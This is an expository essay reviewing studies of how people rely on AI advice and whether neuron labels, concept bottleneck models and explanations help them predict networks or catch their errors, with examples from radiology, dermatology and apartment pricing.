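Suppose someone values an apartment at $800,000, learns that the network values it at $1.2 million, and settles on $1 million. The weight of advice is 200,000/400,000 = 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the network's estimate.

Giving a network's advice a high weight is good only if the advice is good. Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The table shows how three people might use its answers.

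| | Times the person follows the network when it is right (out of 80) | Times the person follows it when it is wrong (out of 20) | Person's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Ben | 75 | 5 | 90 |
| Cal | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Ben and Cal both follow the network 80 times, which matches its accuracy, but Ben gets 90 answers right and Cal only 60. Over-reliance means following the network when it is wrong. To detect this, a study must include some wrong answers from the network and analyse them separately. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) does so by comparing physicians' reliance on an AI system when its answers were right with their reliance when its answers were wrong.

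Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing how much they rely on it. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and still rely on it in practice.

Over-reliance can be severe. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment did not test whether explanations would have helped the radiologists notice the errors.

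### Guessing which image activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pictures help people predict how strongly single units of InceptionV1 activate. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The reference images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images from feature visualisation.

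In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. So the synthetic images were informative about this unaltered network, although Geirhos and colleagues showed that such images can be manipulated. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between lay people and participants familiar with such networks.

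The participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images seemed. The ratings varied widely from person to person and were neutral on average, so people could use these images to make good predictions without finding them intuitive.

These results are only indirect evidence about labels, because the participants saw pictures instead of words. A label usually summarises pictures like these, so it leaves out some of what they show. But a good label could save people the effort of finding the pattern themselves.

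In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time. The newer networks were larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet, but none had units that were easier to predict.

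Both studies made the task as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs on two networks. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where only 1% of photographs activate the unit more strongly. At that level, people given synthetic references performed close to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict with less extreme photographs.

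One of the two networks was ResNet-50, in which most of a neuron's effect comes from its weaker activations. The strongly activating images, on which people predict neurons best, therefore account for very little of what those neurons do.

Even the figure of 80% overstates how well people understood the units. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference images that strongly activate each unit with images from the middle of its ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could work by elimination. If the images that barely activate a unit show corn, and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer. In the original study, people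 were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, so the improvement over these new baselines was larger for the transformer.

Colin and colleagues then designed a task without this shortcut. They showed people what activates a unit and asked them to click where it would fire in a new photograph. The analysis included 377 participants, some of whom described the units in words instead of clicking. The units came from six networks and were sparse autoencoder entries, not neurons. The networks' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

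The people who wrote descriptions also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for the network DINOv2, at 3.68, though it had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between people's descriptions. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that people can feel most confident about a network whose units they understand poorly.

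Success on these tasks is also weak evidence that people can predict the whole network's output, because nobody had to guess it. Suppose a network labels a scene a ski resort when the activations of its "snow" and "house" units add up to more than 10. Someone correctly judges that photograph A activates both units more than photograph B does. The activations for A could be 4 and 3, which isn't enough, or 8 and 6, which is. That person still can't tell whether the network will label either photograph a ski resort.

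### When people can see the whole model

A much simpler model makes it possible to test people's predictions and reliance together. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used one that estimates the price of apartments in New York City. Its simpler version has the form

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

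The names of the model's inputs are certain to be correct, so any problem must come from how people use the information. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, some saw a version with eight inputs instead of two. Within each experiment, everyone judged the same apartments and, with one exception, saw the same predictions, so the groups differed in how much they knew about the model.

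In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. But on ordinary apartments, their price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than the other group's were. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

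The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes the price far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, they saw the model first, and the formula again made them worse, unless a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. This explanation fits all four experiments, although in the first two, people's own guesses of the model's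 prediction may also have pulled their estimates upwards.

In the first two experiments, the people given the most information, the eight-input formula, were also the worst at predicting the model and made the largest errors in their own estimates. A list of labelled neurons would give people far more to read than eight weights.

The participants were lay people doing a short online task, so professionals with more time might do better. Still, the experiments show that people can predict a model well without becoming better at recognising its mistakes.

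### Showing people the concepts behind an answer

Concept bottleneck models, whose users can see and correct the named concepts behind an answer, are closer to labelled neural networks. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested such models with 705 lay people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Others identified two species of sparrow, using features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people were right with different kinds of help.

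| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts did clearly better than people without help, and slightly better than the model, which scored 80%. But their advantage over people who saw only the answer was too small to be statistically significant in either task.

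The two items that the model got wrong are the best test of over-reliance. For emails, people who saw only the answer accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 32% for people who also saw the concepts they couldn't change. This is encouraging, but the difference was barely significant, and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who changed at least one were right 86% of the time, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who changed concepts may have been more motivated to begin with, but doubt that this explains the whole gap, since leaving out those who changed nothing did not affect the results of the email study.

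Groups given different kinds of help from the model didn't differ significantly on the full trust questionnaire. But people who changed concepts were less inclined to say that the system could outperform a novice, possibly because they had seen it misidentify simple features, which would be a good reason to trust it less.

Medicine is a harder test because experts can compare the concepts with their own knowledge. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology specialists and trainees to diagnose ten skin images each with a bottleneck model that diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. The doctors agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time when they changed concepts, and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts brought the doctors'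 trust closer to the model's accuracy.

The evidence for that is weak. Ben and Cal show that people can agree with a model at the right overall rate and still make very different decisions. The doctors may also have changed concepts mainly in cases where they already doubted the model. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. In a companion study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. Changing concepts made players agree with the model more but did not significantly improve their play.

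Two larger studies tested concept explanations for melanoma diagnosis. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. The improvement in their accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a significant improvement. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. Their accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, a difference of about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This time the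 system showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. Chanda and colleagues think the extra information in the earlier study may have confused people, which would fit the apartment experiments.

Part of the gain may have come from practice, because the dermatologists always saw the images without explanations first and with explanations second. The average also doesn't show whether they caught more of the system's errors or accepted more of its correct answers.

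The kind of explanation may also matter. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* compares studies of prostate scans. In one study, ten radiologists gave poor ratings to explanations that marked which parts of an image had influenced the system. In another, seven radiologists used interactive, concept-based explanations, with good results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. The samples are tiny and the designs differ, so this is only a hint that concepts work better.

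Expertise seems to protect people somewhat from accepting wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. It also reports that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

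### From a readable network to a trustworthy one

Understanding how a network decides can show people that it behaves badly. Advocates of labels often assume that this understanding lets people trust the network, but their trust is only an attitude towards it, and whether the network is trustworthy depends on how it behaves. For example, a loan model might have a unit labelled "poor neighbourhood" with a large negative effect on the result. Everyone can read that model, but applicants from poor neighbourhoods have good reason not to trust it.

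People can also have good reasons to trust something they don't understand. Doctors had seen aspirin relieve patients' pain, so they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. A long record of correct answers on similar cases can likewise give people good reason to trust a network.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that checking a system's answers is a more reliable way to make AI trustworthy than explaining them. It cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI system that explained its answers. The bias may have caused the drop, rather than the explanations, but the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

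Defenders of labels can reply that understanding a network helps people find faults that ordinary tests miss. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside moles that worry them, so most training photographs of melanomas include one. A network could learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer and still do very well on test photographs from the same clinics. If one of its units fired on rulers and raised the melanoma score, an accurate label for that unit would reveal the problem.

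INVERT found a real fault of this kind, a neuron that had learned to use Chinese text as a sign of cartons. The researchers discovered it only after adding pictures with Chinese text, so the label confirmed what they already suspected.

In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed apartments that it would get wrong. Seeing the same formula made participants less likely to correct this error. The researchers were looking for ways to make the model fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. This suggests that labels may be more useful to people who audit a network than to people who use its answers.

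Another argument for labels is that no set of tests can cover every case in which a network will be used. Testing the melanoma network on another thousand photographs from the same clinics would probably not expose its reliance on rulers. With a label, people could recognize that the network may make mistakes on photographs from a clinic that uses rulers differently, before running it on any of them.

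This is the strongest reason to want labels as well as tests, but it holds only if the label is still accurate for the new photographs. Even if it isn't, the warning about rulers is useful because it helps people choose which photographs to test next. A list of labels with nothing worrying on it is much less informative, since the network may rely on something that nobody has labelled.

People who have to act on a network's answers may need other kinds of help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose asking them for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases, and showing the model's internal details only on request. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two ideas, but they didn't test showing details only on request.
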